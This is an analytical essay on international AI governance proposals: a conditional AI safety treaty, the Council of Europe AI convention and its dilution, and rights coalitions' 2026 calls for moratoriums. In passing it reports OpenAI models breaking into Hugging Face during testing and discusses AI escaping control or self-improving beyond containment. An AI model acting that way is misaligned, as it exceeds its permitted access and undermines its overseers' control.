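The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which TIME published in 2024, proposes that the United States, China and any other signatories promise to halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI comes too close to escaping human control. The treaty was meant to be easier for governments to accept than an immediate pause. It built on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in *Science*, under which developers or governments agree in advance what they will do if a dangerous capability appears.

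Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten turned this into a procedure in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025):

1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set a compute threshold and revise it when necessary.
2. Developers above the threshold give public evaluators access to the inner workings of their models at intervals during development.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developers' security, risk management and attitude to safety.
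4. Cloud companies identify their large customers and report how much compute they use, while states trace chips and carry out inspections.
5. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states that are party to the treaty ensure that its development stops.

Developers would have duties as soon as they crossed the compute threshold, but a halt would require a finding of danger. The rules would cover both military and civilian models, with no exemption for an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues expected the audits and cloud reporting to be possible soon, but said that tracking devices in chips and tests for dangerous capabilities needed more research.

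The 2025 version is narrower than the TIME article, which called for a halt to all potentially unsafe training once the danger point came near. In the paper, the institutes judge one model at a time. This could be too little, because if they stopped only the model they had tested, a competitor with the same capability could carry on. The scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* avoids this problem, because other developers would stop related work as well. An incident in June 2026 illustrates the problem. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company replied that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability in question, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

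The main criticism is that the trigger may come too late. In the notes to its draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI advises against merely keeping open the option of a shutdown. It considers the situation already out of hand and doubts that it will become much clearer in time. Scher added that learning to align AI systems may take a lot of time, and that some plans would leave only a couple of months for it.

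The tests are an unreliable warning of danger. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations reliable and comprehensive, and cited a warning from the UK's institute that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also described Luca Righetti's concern that a worrying result may not persuade a government to act. A model that answers hard biology questions can't necessarily help a novice build a weapon, so a government under pressure from industry could dismiss the result. Righetti suggested tests that would be harder to dismiss, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with AI help could do the laboratory work. Such trials take months, and developers could release a stronger model before the results arrived.

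The Observatory's answer is to put the treaty in place early, partly because people could lose control of a model during training, before its developer releases it. Frequent tests during development would shorten the delay. The developer would also have to convince the institutes that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk, and they could demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the danger stays below a set level. Shifting much of the burden of proof to the developer improves the design considerably. But if the institutes applied this requirement strictly, they might have to stop many models at the outset, which would bring the conditional treaty close to the pause that the Observatory had called hard to sell. The requirement also doesn't protect against a model that causes harm during the test, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

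MIRI has not entirely rejected the approach, and its technical governance team is working on proposals for governments that want to keep the option of a shutdown.

### Where the plans differ most

| Plan | What triggers the halt | Who may still do research | Who enforces it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's global pause | The treaty itself, for models above roughly GPT-4's level | Anyone below the limits, with the agency's approval for all but small models | An international agency and national governments | Guaranteed safety and democratic control; possibly never |
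| MAGIC | National moratoriums, then a treaty | One international facility; others may build smaller or narrow systems | Member states, through cloud companies and export controls | No stated end outside the facility |
| *A Narrow Path* | National laws, immediately | Licensed developers, and later a joint international project | National regulators, then international institutions | After some 20 years, if the science is ready |
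| Conditional treaty | A finding that a model's risk is unacceptable | Everyone whose models pass | States, on the findings of AI safety institutes | Presumably when the institutes are satisfied |

The proposed compute thresholds range from Miotti and Wasil's 10²¹ FLOP to PauseAI's 10²⁵. A single H100 chip at peak speed would reach the lower threshold in under 12 days and the higher one in more than 300 years. A treaty with the lower threshold would have to cover almost any laboratory with a good computer, while one with the higher threshold could concentrate on large data centres.

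The conditional treaty has an enforcement weakness that the other three plans only partly share. The most revealing tests require deep access and security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The American institute would mostly judge American companies, and other countries would have to accept its results. A government that wanted to stay ahead could press its institute to find the risk acceptable. The Observatory suggested that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but under its plan states would still decide whether to stop a model. When the Observatory wrote its plan, China had no official institute, and five Chinese organisations shared the work.

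All four plans are vague about how the halt would end. PauseAI requires a safety guarantee that no one can currently give for a large language model, and then the approval of enough countries. MAGIC's staff would judge the safety of their own work, which gives ambitious scientists a reason to be optimistic. ControlAI's 20 years is an estimate of how long its measures should hold, not an expiry date. A treaty could instead run for a fixed period and set up an organisation at the start to write the conditions for resuming development. States would then know how long their commitment would last, but the organisation might not agree on conditions by the deadline.

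Even a proven method for building safe AI might not be enough to justify ending a halt. The Existential Risk Observatory argued in TIME that one friendly AI does not necessarily stop unfriendly ones. Lifting the limits for a careful developer could help a careless one catch up. Whether the careful developer's systems could then protect everyone else depends on whether AI favours defence over attack. The Observatory noted in 2025 that many AI safety projects assume it does, and that very little research had tested this assumption.

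## Human-rights groups and the Council of Europe's AI convention

Human-rights groups were in a stronger position than the campaigners who wanted to halt superintelligence, whose plans were written for negotiations that had not begun. Governments had been negotiating a binding AI treaty at the Council of Europe since 2022, so human-rights groups could press for changes to actual clauses. They wanted human rights to apply whenever a government or company used AI, and they wanted a few uses banned, but they did not seek a halt to AI development.

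The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It is separate from the European Union, although every EU country belongs to it. Its AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, number 225 in its treaty series. A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law and later agreements. This one is meant to keep everything people do with an AI system, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit compute or mention superintelligence.

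### Inside the plenary, outside the drafting group

The Council's Committee of Ministers mandated a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to negotiate a framework convention that would apply across all sectors, contain general principles and be "conducive to innovation". The member states negotiated alongside the EU and eleven non-member states (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay from the Americas, plus Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See). According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty (2024), 68 civil society and industry representatives also took part as observers.

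The observers could attend plenary sessions, but the committee limited its drafting group to potential parties. *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (Euractiv, 2023) reported that the United States had asked for this because the participating countries did not want their positions known. In January 2023 some observers asked the committee to reverse the decision. It refused but promised an "inclusive and transparent" process, according to De Capitani's *The CoE Convention on AI*. It is disputed whether the committee had ever properly taken the decision. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites anonymous sources who told Euractiv that the secretariat, under American pressure, had simply recorded the US proposal in the minutes as agreed.

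The exclusion mattered because the drafting group did most of the work. In June 2023 Euractiv expected four or five more drafting meetings but only one plenary before the committee adopted the text. De Capitani, a trustee of the European branch of the campaigning research group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), calculated that observers would have less than 24 hours to read the revised draft at the final meeting in March 2024. The groups therefore relied on public letters, governments that already agreed with them, and leaks to journalists.

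### From eleven demands to two

In January 2023, seven organisations signed Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), which made eleven demands. They included coverage of private companies and national security, effective redress, and a ban on systems that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, such as AI that leads to mass surveillance by police or migration authorities. In July, eleven organisations set out eight objectives in a second statement, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023).

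By 2024 the campaign had narrowed to two demands: that the convention cover the public and private sectors equally, and that it contain no blanket exemptions for national security and defence. On 24 January 2024 campaigners sent these demands to the EU and its governments in CAIDP's *Open Letter to CoE AI Convention Negotiators* (2024). A version dated 5 March, AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), addressed all the negotiating states. More than 90 organisations signed it, including Reporters Without Borders, the European Broadcasting Union and EUROMIL, which represents military trade unions. The focus on scope made sense because the scope clause determines where the rest of the convention applies, and governments had not yet agreed on it.

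On the same day as the CAIDP letter, the Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade body, wrote to the US Secretary of State. In its *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), the association strongly advised against binding standards for private industry and warned against handing US regulatory authority to an "unelected European body".

### Private companies

In June 2023 the United States proposed that the convention should bind only public bodies unless a state chose to extend it to companies. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the talks reached a stalemate in January 2024, when the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that covered companies. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies.

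The compromise is Article 3(1) of the convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Subparagraph (a) requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a city's benefits system. Subparagraph (b) requires it to "address risks and impacts" from all other private activity in line with the convention's object and purpose. Each party must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's main chapters to companies or by "other appropriate measures".

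The demand for equal coverage was therefore diluted. A party cannot ignore companies, as the American proposal would have allowed, but its duty can be very light. The explanatory report allows parties to rely on administrative and even voluntary measures, without new legislation. A government could arguably cite promises like those that seven AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 as evidence of compliance. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) argues that the lack of clarity would make the law less predictable in the sector that develops and deploys much of the technology.

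Norway has declared that it will apply the main chapters to companies, the EU that it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine that it will take "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly had strongly urged all member states to apply the convention fully to private actors, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

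### National security and defence

Under Article 3(2), a party does not have to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Such activities must still be consistent with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely.

The negotiators refused this demand. Article 3(2) attaches conditions to the exemption, but they add little because states already had to obey international law. The drafters narrowed the exemption in the explanatory report, which keeps ordinary police work within the convention unless national security is at stake. It also covers "dual use" systems when a state uses them for purposes other than national security. However, the state itself makes the initial judgement about whether national security is involved, and no body under the convention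 can overrule it. AlgorithmWatch warned that governments could use the label for facial recognition in public places, border control or scanning people's social media profiles. People could still challenge such uses before the European Court of Human Rights in Council of Europe countries, but not in the United States.

The drafters had a legal reason to exempt defence, since the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes it from the organisation's work. They copied the statute's wording, so the campaigners were asking for something that the Council probably couldn't give. The statute doesn't exclude national security, but the EU, the campaigners' strongest ally on private companies, wanted a treaty consistent with its AI Act, which has a national security exemption. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* linked the treaty's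 exemptions to the EU's wish for consistency and described them as much broader than the Act's.

Article 3(3) also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The 2024 letters did not object to this exemption, but because of it the convention hardly covers the training of new models, which the frontier AI drafts are meant to restrict.

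### Moratoriums and bans

The first public draft, the "zero draft" of January 2023, had an article on prohibited AI practices. The final text prohibits none, but Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The article requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a ban or a milder measure, but leaves the outcome to the party. According to the explanatory report, each party also decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It should consider a ban only for an unacceptable risk, after checking whether the risk can be reduced, and should review any ban so that the ban can be lifted later. The article sets no deadline for the assessment and does not oblige a party to publish it. A government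 could comply fully by considering live facial recognition and concluding that safeguards are enough.

It is fairer to say that the negotiators diluted the groups' demands than that they refused them. This text is close to a refusal of the January 2023 statement, whose signers named uses to prohibit, but the groups had softened their wording by July. They then wanted each party to "provide for a moratorium or ban on certain applications" where it considered this appropriate and necessary, with clear guidelines and criteria, which also left the decision to each state. The negotiators kept the idea but removed the criteria and the obligation to act.

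Willing states could still agree on a real ban by adding a protocol to the AI convention, without reopening its main text. The convention's preamble allows for further instruments of this kind. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) pointed to the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine, a general treaty to which states later added a protocol prohibiting human cloning.

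### Remedies

The groups came closest to success on remedies. Article 14 requires parties to ensure "accessible and effective remedies" for human-rights violations that result from AI. Parties must have measures to document systems that could significantly affect human rights, give affected people enough information to contest a decision, and let them complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which the drafters expected to include human review of decisions.

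If a welfare office rejects a disabled woman's claim largely because an AI system scored it as fraudulent, under the convention she should be able to get enough information to challenge the decision and have somewhere to complain. If a bank's system rejects her loan application, the same provisions apply in a country that, like Norway, chose to extend them to private companies, while a country that made Ukraine's choice could deal with the bank in some other way. If an intelligence agency's system flags her as a security risk, the convention may offer her no protection.

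Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that a state's international obligations already do, and in a form consistent with its domestic legal system. Each party also decides when a system has a "significant" effect and when it has "substantially informed" a decision. The drafters say they did not intend to create new human rights. Still, the duty to provide information is useful, since people rarely challenge an automated decision they don't know about or understand. The convention mostly met the demand where it applies in full.

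The groups' other objectives of July 2023 had mixed results:

| Demand | Adopted clause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treat human rights as rights, not as "principles" | Chapter III consists of principles; Article 4 requires respect for human-rights obligations that already exist | Diluted |
| Put international human-rights law above national law | Article 6 lets each state apply the principles in a way that suits its legal system; Article 21 protects existing rights | Diluted |
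| Compulsory impact assessments for public bodies and high-risk systems | Article 16 requires measures to assess risks, but states may limit detailed assessment to certain categories of system | Diluted |
| A compulsory public register of systems | None; Article 14 requires documentation, mainly for authorised bodies | Refused |
| Independent oversight at national and European level | Article 26 requires independent national oversight; a Conference of the Parties can make non-binding recommendations | Met nationally, refused at European level |

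Campaigners also lost an operative clause on health and the environment. According to ECNL's *CoE and AI Convention*, the Council's Conference of International NGOs asked in spring 2024 for the clause to be restored. Both subjects now appear only in the preamble.

### What American participation cost

The official reason for the flexible wording is that the parties have different legal systems and use AI in very different settings. The explanatory report also mentions the goal of letting as many countries as possible join. For example, Article 33 lets federal countries, such as the United States and Canada, limit their duties where power belongs to their states or provinces.

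The strongest reason was probably the wish to keep the United States in the treaty. Euractiv reported in 2023 that the secretariat had accepted the American opt-in idea to secure broad participation. A source suggested that the secretariat also hoped for US funding to promote the treaty, as with the Council's Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The case for compromise was that most of the largest AI companies are American. In March 2024, as the last round of talks began, CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* warned that the treaty would lose power and reach if the United States, Canada and Japan did not sign.

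De Capitani argued that the concessions to non-members went too far. These states had no vote in the Committee of Ministers, he wrote, and might refuse to sign even after getting what they wanted. He feared that the result would be an "empty shell" that legitimized practices below European standards. The United States did sign on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, but none of the three has ratified. American ratification is very unlikely under President Trump, who opposes binding rules on AI, and a treaty normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

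So far the concessions have brought signatures from outside Europe but no legal commitments. They have weakened protections against private companies fairly little for people in the EU and Norway, because Article 22 allows parties to go further than the convention requires and both have chosen to. Protections are weaker wherever a government takes the lighter option. The campaign may have limited the damage, since the final clause on companies is stronger than the American proposal, but the Commission was defending the same position and their influence is impossible to separate.

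### One ratification in two years

The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. By 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, 20 states and the EU had signed it. Five of those states are outside the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, which it did at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

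The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 other members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Article 30 then requires a wait of at least three months. Even if four states had ratified the day after the database's October count, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. It was therefore not in force at the end of 2026 and had no parties in the full sense.

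The delay is partly due to the usual wait for approval at home. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep", also gives a political reason. Once the convention is in force, the Conference of the Parties would begin to interpret it and follow its implementation, which could gradually create common expectations that governments would find awkward. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mainly a way for states to show support for rights-based AI rules.

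It is too early to call the delay a failure. The Budapest Convention, which also needed five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, took two years and seven months to enter into force. To match that, the AI convention would have to enter into force by April 2027. Until it does, signatories must not defeat its object and purpose, but they do not have to report on companies, assess whether any ban is needed or provide the remedies in Article 14.

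## Rights coalitions' demands for global bans and binding rules

Neither China, India nor any African government took part in the Council of Europe's negotiations, so rights groups that wanted global rules also worked at the United Nations. There they asked for legal duties for companies, a larger say for poorer countries and a halt to particular uses of AI. Until 2026 they mostly left the campaign against frontier AI itself to others.

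### Harms that already exist

On the first day of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, British and American rights organisations and AI experts issued a joint communiqué. They wanted governments to regulate well-established harms instead of focusing narrowly on frontier models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Civil society attendees of the AI Safety Summit urge prioritising regulation* (2023). CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023) gives examples of these harms, including software that influences workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric systems in schools and migration control. Computer Weekly reported that other critics called the summit a closed-door event. They complained that the companies behind frontier systems were trying to shape the rules, while the workers and communities affected by AI had no representation.

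In July 2026 two coalitions from the global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, took the argument about power further in a joint statement to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Global Digital Justice Forum has 45 member organisations and the Global South Alliance has 26. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), they argued that AI had entrenched "neocolonial structures of development". They wrote that a handful of American and Chinese companies controlled more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity and captured the value of the technology, while trade, tax and intellectual-property rules put developing countries at a disadvantage. The data-centre figure shows concentration but does not by itself show harm. A country can benefit from AI that runs abroad if it gets access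 on good terms, so the coalitions' case depends on the terms being bad.

### A moratorium on the sale and use of some systems

According to CADE, the two coalitions also wanted a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of AI that seriously endangers human rights. They named remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. Unlike a compute limit, this moratorium depends on what people do with a system, so it would cover a small face-recognition program but not a very large chatbot. The idea is older than the treaty campaigns. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human-rights chief, called for a moratorium on systems that seriously threatened human rights until adequate safeguards existed, and for a ban on those that could not comply with human-rights law.

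Remote biometric recognition shows why the choice between a moratorium and a ban matters. A camera records everyone who passes, and software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for people on a watchlist. Suppose police scan 100,000 travellers at a station, ten of whom are on the watchlist. If the system recognises nine of the ten but wrongly matches one in every thousand other travellers, it produces about 109 alerts, about 100 of them for the wrong person. A government could reasonably end a moratorium once such errors became rare and courts supervised the searches, but a ban would still apply.

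Many rights groups object to the surveillance itself, however accurate it is, because a system that never made a mistake would be even better at following protesters and journalists. Meeting this objection requires a ban. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation based in London, explained that civil society asks for red lines where the risks are too high for a society to take and often fall hardest on historically marginalised groups. It also noted that some campaigners who want a technology banned have asked only for a moratorium. A moratorium is easier for a government to accept, but sellers can later argue that the safeguards now exist and the moratorium should end.

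Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or characteristics and treating them better or worse as a result. Spyware secretly collects data from a person's phone. Much of it relies on ordinary hacking rather than AI, so a treaty limited to AI would not cover everything the coalitions want to stop.

The demand is hard to enforce because governments are the main buyers of several of these systems. Limits on facial recognition or spyware would require states to restrain their own police and intelligence services, while limits on frontier AI would restrain companies. The Council of Europe's negotiators had already refused to restrain states' national security activities. Including sales in the ban helps a little, because a country that exports spyware can stop its companies from selling it even if the buyers refuse to join.

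States have accepted parts of these demands. UNESCO's members recommended in 2021, in a non-binding text, that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The EU has since banned some forms of social scoring and restricted live facial recognition by police, but its law is not global. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also give mass surveillance and social scoring as examples of red lines, so the rights and safety campaigns already overlap on these uses.

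### A treaty on multinational companies

The two coalitions also want states to adopt the proposed UN treaty on transnational corporations. Human-rights treaties bind states, not companies. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies to carry out due diligence, which means looking for, preventing and repairing harm in their operations and supply chains, but the principles are voluntary. People harmed by a local contractor often cannot sue the foreign company that hired it. The proposed treaty would require states to make due diligence law and give victims better access to courts. That could help workers like those in Kenya who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT as employees of a contractor.

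Unlike nearly all the others, this demand has a negotiating mandate, which the UN Human Rights Council granted in June 2014 by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. China voted in favour, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan voted against. Twelve years later, the two coalitions were still asking for the treaty's adoption. This history is a warning to the organisers of the Global Call, who hope that a group of willing states will open talks on red lines, because talks can go on for many years when the home countries of the most important companies do not want a result. The treaty could still matter without the United States, because states that joined could apply it to American companies operating on their territory.

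### Human-rights duties in the UN's AI talks

In the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement of September 2024, UN member states promised to set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI. Rights groups formed the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS to influence the UN's 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a process that began in 2003. The coalition, whose members include Access Now and ARTICLE 19, wanted international human-rights law to guide the review.

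This approach appeals to campaigners because much of the law already binds states, so they need not wait for a new treaty. But it does not bind all states equally. Of the two governments that matter most for advanced AI, China has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, and the United States has long denied that the covenant applies to its actions abroad.

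The coalitions from the global South wanted more from the Dialogue than respect for existing rights. They asked states to apply the environmental law principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country shares a task but richer countries carry more of the cost. For AI, this would mean global commitments to help pay for locally led infrastructure and models in poorer countries.

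The coalitions also proposed a "CERN for AI", by which they meant a network of public research centres that would give researchers and innovators from developing countries access to computing power. The signers of the 2023 treaty letter had used the same phrase for a laboratory devoted to safety. A treaty could create both, but support for one does not imply support for the other, since the signers wanted to restrict large training runs and the coalitions want more countries to be able to do their own research.

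More than 50 organisations and experts, including Save the Children and Amnesty International, made a narrower request, asking governments at the Dialogue to adopt ten measures to make AI safe for children. Global Network Initiative (2026) reported that participants at a side event in Geneva agreed the UN had created places for exchange but had failed to show how outsiders' contributions shaped the results.

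### The call for a halt in September 2026

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Less than three weeks earlier, Dario Amodei had asked his industry to slow down and the UN's human-rights chief had appealed to states and companies to act on frontier AI. The signers said they worked on digital rights, labour rights, corporate accountability, gender and racial justice, education, the environment and civil liberties. *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), from Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group that signed the call, includes the text.

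The signers cited experts' warnings that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, a risk that many rights groups had treated as a distraction in 2023. They listed it alongside mass fraud, surveillance, AI in weapons, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth. The next day, the organisation that had publicised the number of signers published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. Three years earlier, PauseAI would have been a much more likely source of such a headline.

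The signers defined frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans". Most campaigners define it by capability or compute instead. The signers' definition fits their concerns, but a regulator would have to decide which models meet it, and companies would argue that theirs do not.

They asked governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier models and to begin negotiating a binding international agreement. They asked companies to stop development, deployment and sale at once, and investors to pause financing, disclose their exposure and press the companies they own shares in to stop. Only the demand to companies covered deployment. If companies complied, existing chatbots that met the definition would go offline, which goes much further than the 2023 pause letter. Under the demand to governments, a free service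 could perhaps continue while a paid one could not.

The request to investors is unusual among these campaigns and needs no treaty. It could hurt companies that depend on outside capital, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but would affect Google much less, because Google can pay for AI with money from its other businesses.

The moratorium would stay in place until five conditions were met:

1. Independent assessors check advanced and autonomous models before release against internationally agreed safety and human-rights standards. Regulators have access to the systems and information they need, and certification covers containment and shutdown.
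2. Companies disclose their spending on AI development and on safety, along with serious incidents, identified risks, failed tests and what they did to correct them.
3. Companies carry out continuing human-rights and environmental due diligence throughout the AI value chain, with civil and criminal liability for companies and their executives.
4. Governments prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun people's ability to contain it.
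5. Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors, including health and finance.

These conditions are easier to check than those in the 2025 superintelligence statement, which depend on scientific consensus and public support. A government can see whether a disclosure law exists. But it is unclear whether the second and third conditions require laws or good behaviour by companies. If they require good behaviour, one company that hides a failed test could prolong the halt for everyone. If they require only laws, the halt could end while companies are still evading them.

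Under the first condition, governments would have to agree on international standards before anyone could resume work, so a state could try to prolong the halt by blocking agreement or to end it sooner by pushing for weak standards. The fourth condition would replace part of the moratorium with a lasting ban. It resembles the Global Call's red line on self-improvement, but the Global Call would allow self-improvement that people explicitly authorise.

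None of the five includes PauseAI's requirement that researchers first find a reliable way to control advanced AI. Once the institutions existed, companies could resume development, and the assessors would have to catch each dangerous model. The moratorium is therefore more likely to end, and the quality of the assessors matters much more. Checks before release would also come too late to prevent an incident during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

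### The MAP-AI letter

Three days later, another rights coalition, the Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance project (MAP-AI), published a letter that sought measures other than a comprehensive treaty. MAP-AI is a joint initiative of a research centre at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, which brings together civil society, academics, investors and technology companies on free expression and privacy. The letter's 80 initial signers asked governments to base AI rules and international cooperation on human-rights law, according to MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance* (2026). They asked companies to commit to the UN's Guiding Principles and similar standards, and the UN to use its panel and Dialogue to build agreement on a baseline set of issues.

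The MAP-AI signers wanted several coherent initiatives that build on existing institutions, rather than a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. They also warned against letting urgency push aside open and democratic lawmaking. They feared both regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, and "inappropriate government action". They demanded that AI rules be narrowly tailored and subject to due process, which makes sense for groups in countries where governments use vaguely worded internet laws against critics.

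A serious argument against an immediate moratorium is that only a few governments could impose one quickly. Those governments would then have the most influence over its conditions, while the countries most MAP-AI signers come from would join later, if at all. The reply is that separate initiatives cannot stop a race between companies, because a developer restrained by one can continue under another. MAP-AI's approach suits discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses, which one country can reduce alone. It is much weaker against a model that could cause harm across borders before the initiatives are consistent with one another.

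*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares the MAP-AI letter with three others. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, so he was comparing his own project's letter with its rivals. He left out the September call for a moratorium; including it would have made the differences look larger.

| Document | Signers | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | US support for tools to pace automated AI development |
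| Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators (September 2026) | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil-society representatives | Standard, enforced conditions for credible outside evaluation |
| Joint call for a moratorium (September 2026) | More than 60 organisations and experts | An immediate halt, then a binding agreement |
| MAP-AI letter (October 2026) | 84 by November, mostly from the global South | Several linked initiatives based on human-rights law |
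| Trust Needs Evidence (October 2026) | 141 academics, officials, company staff and civil-society leaders | Independent evaluation that is comparable between countries |

Pielemeier found that all four letters he examined responded to the fast pace of AI and treated independent oversight as essential, and that three called for shared standards. He also found that few people had signed more than one, and concluded that the field badly lacked coordination. The letters' agreement is rather general. *Pacing the Frontier* describes oversight as something governments might strengthen during a slowdown, whereas for MAP-AI it includes enforcing human-rights rules against governments too.

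### Rights campaigns and safety campaigns compared

The two movements had moved closer together before September. PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute coordinated. So did CAIDP, which had lobbied for stronger human-rights protections in the Council of Europe treaty. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reported that Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, also endorsed it. AI Now's Sarah Myers West had criticised the pause letter in 2023. The declaration's 34 principles range from labelling AI-generated content to avoiding concentrated power, so a union and a group worried about extinction could each find something to support.

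Safety campaigners still give priority to harms that could be irreversible, because a society can correct a bad benefits system later but cannot recover from extinction. Rights campaigners give priority to harms with identifiable victims, because those people need help now and because governments that ignore known harms are unlikely to manage unknown ones. The MAP-AI signers welcomed warnings about future risks as long as they reinforce the older concerns instead of displacing them. The September signers cited both kinds of harm as reasons for the same halt. That may bring more supporters, but a government could also address job losses or fraud and claim to have answered the signers while leaving the training race alone.

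The safety plans' liability rules mostly target a few developers. A regulator would punish them for training above a limit or without a licence, even if no one had been harmed, and *A Narrow Path* would allow individuals to be prosecuted. Rights groups want companies and executives held liable for injuries anywhere in the value chain. Access Now's *AI Action Summit*, a joint statement on warfare, extends this liability to companies that license frontier models to armies or store armies' data.

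Liability for injury gives victims a remedy, but it protects poorly against catastrophe, because a lawsuit comes after the damage and a company cannot compensate a whole society. Penalties for breaking a compute limit can apply before any damage occurs but do not compensate victims, so a treaty would need both. The positions are closer than they were in 2023, because the Pro-Human declaration also calls for criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

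The movements differ most over company support. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and their companies responded favourably, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Safety campaigners can use such support to persuade governments that the danger is real. The September signers also cited developers' warnings, calling them a "significant admission". But they considered voluntary commitments worthless without law, because companies had returned to faster development after each warning.

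Evan Greer, director of the American digital-rights group Fight for the Future, made this argument most sharply in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). She accepted industry leaders' warnings about the danger but distrusted their remedies. She wanted Congress to regulate strictly without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies. PauseAI's suggestion that governments might have to limit the publication of training methods would be hard to reconcile with her position.

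Greer's distinction is sensible. Companies have an interest in rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, so their proposals need checking clause by clause. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. In its reply to *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI placed the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future", whereas the rights groups wanted a halt that September.

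## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

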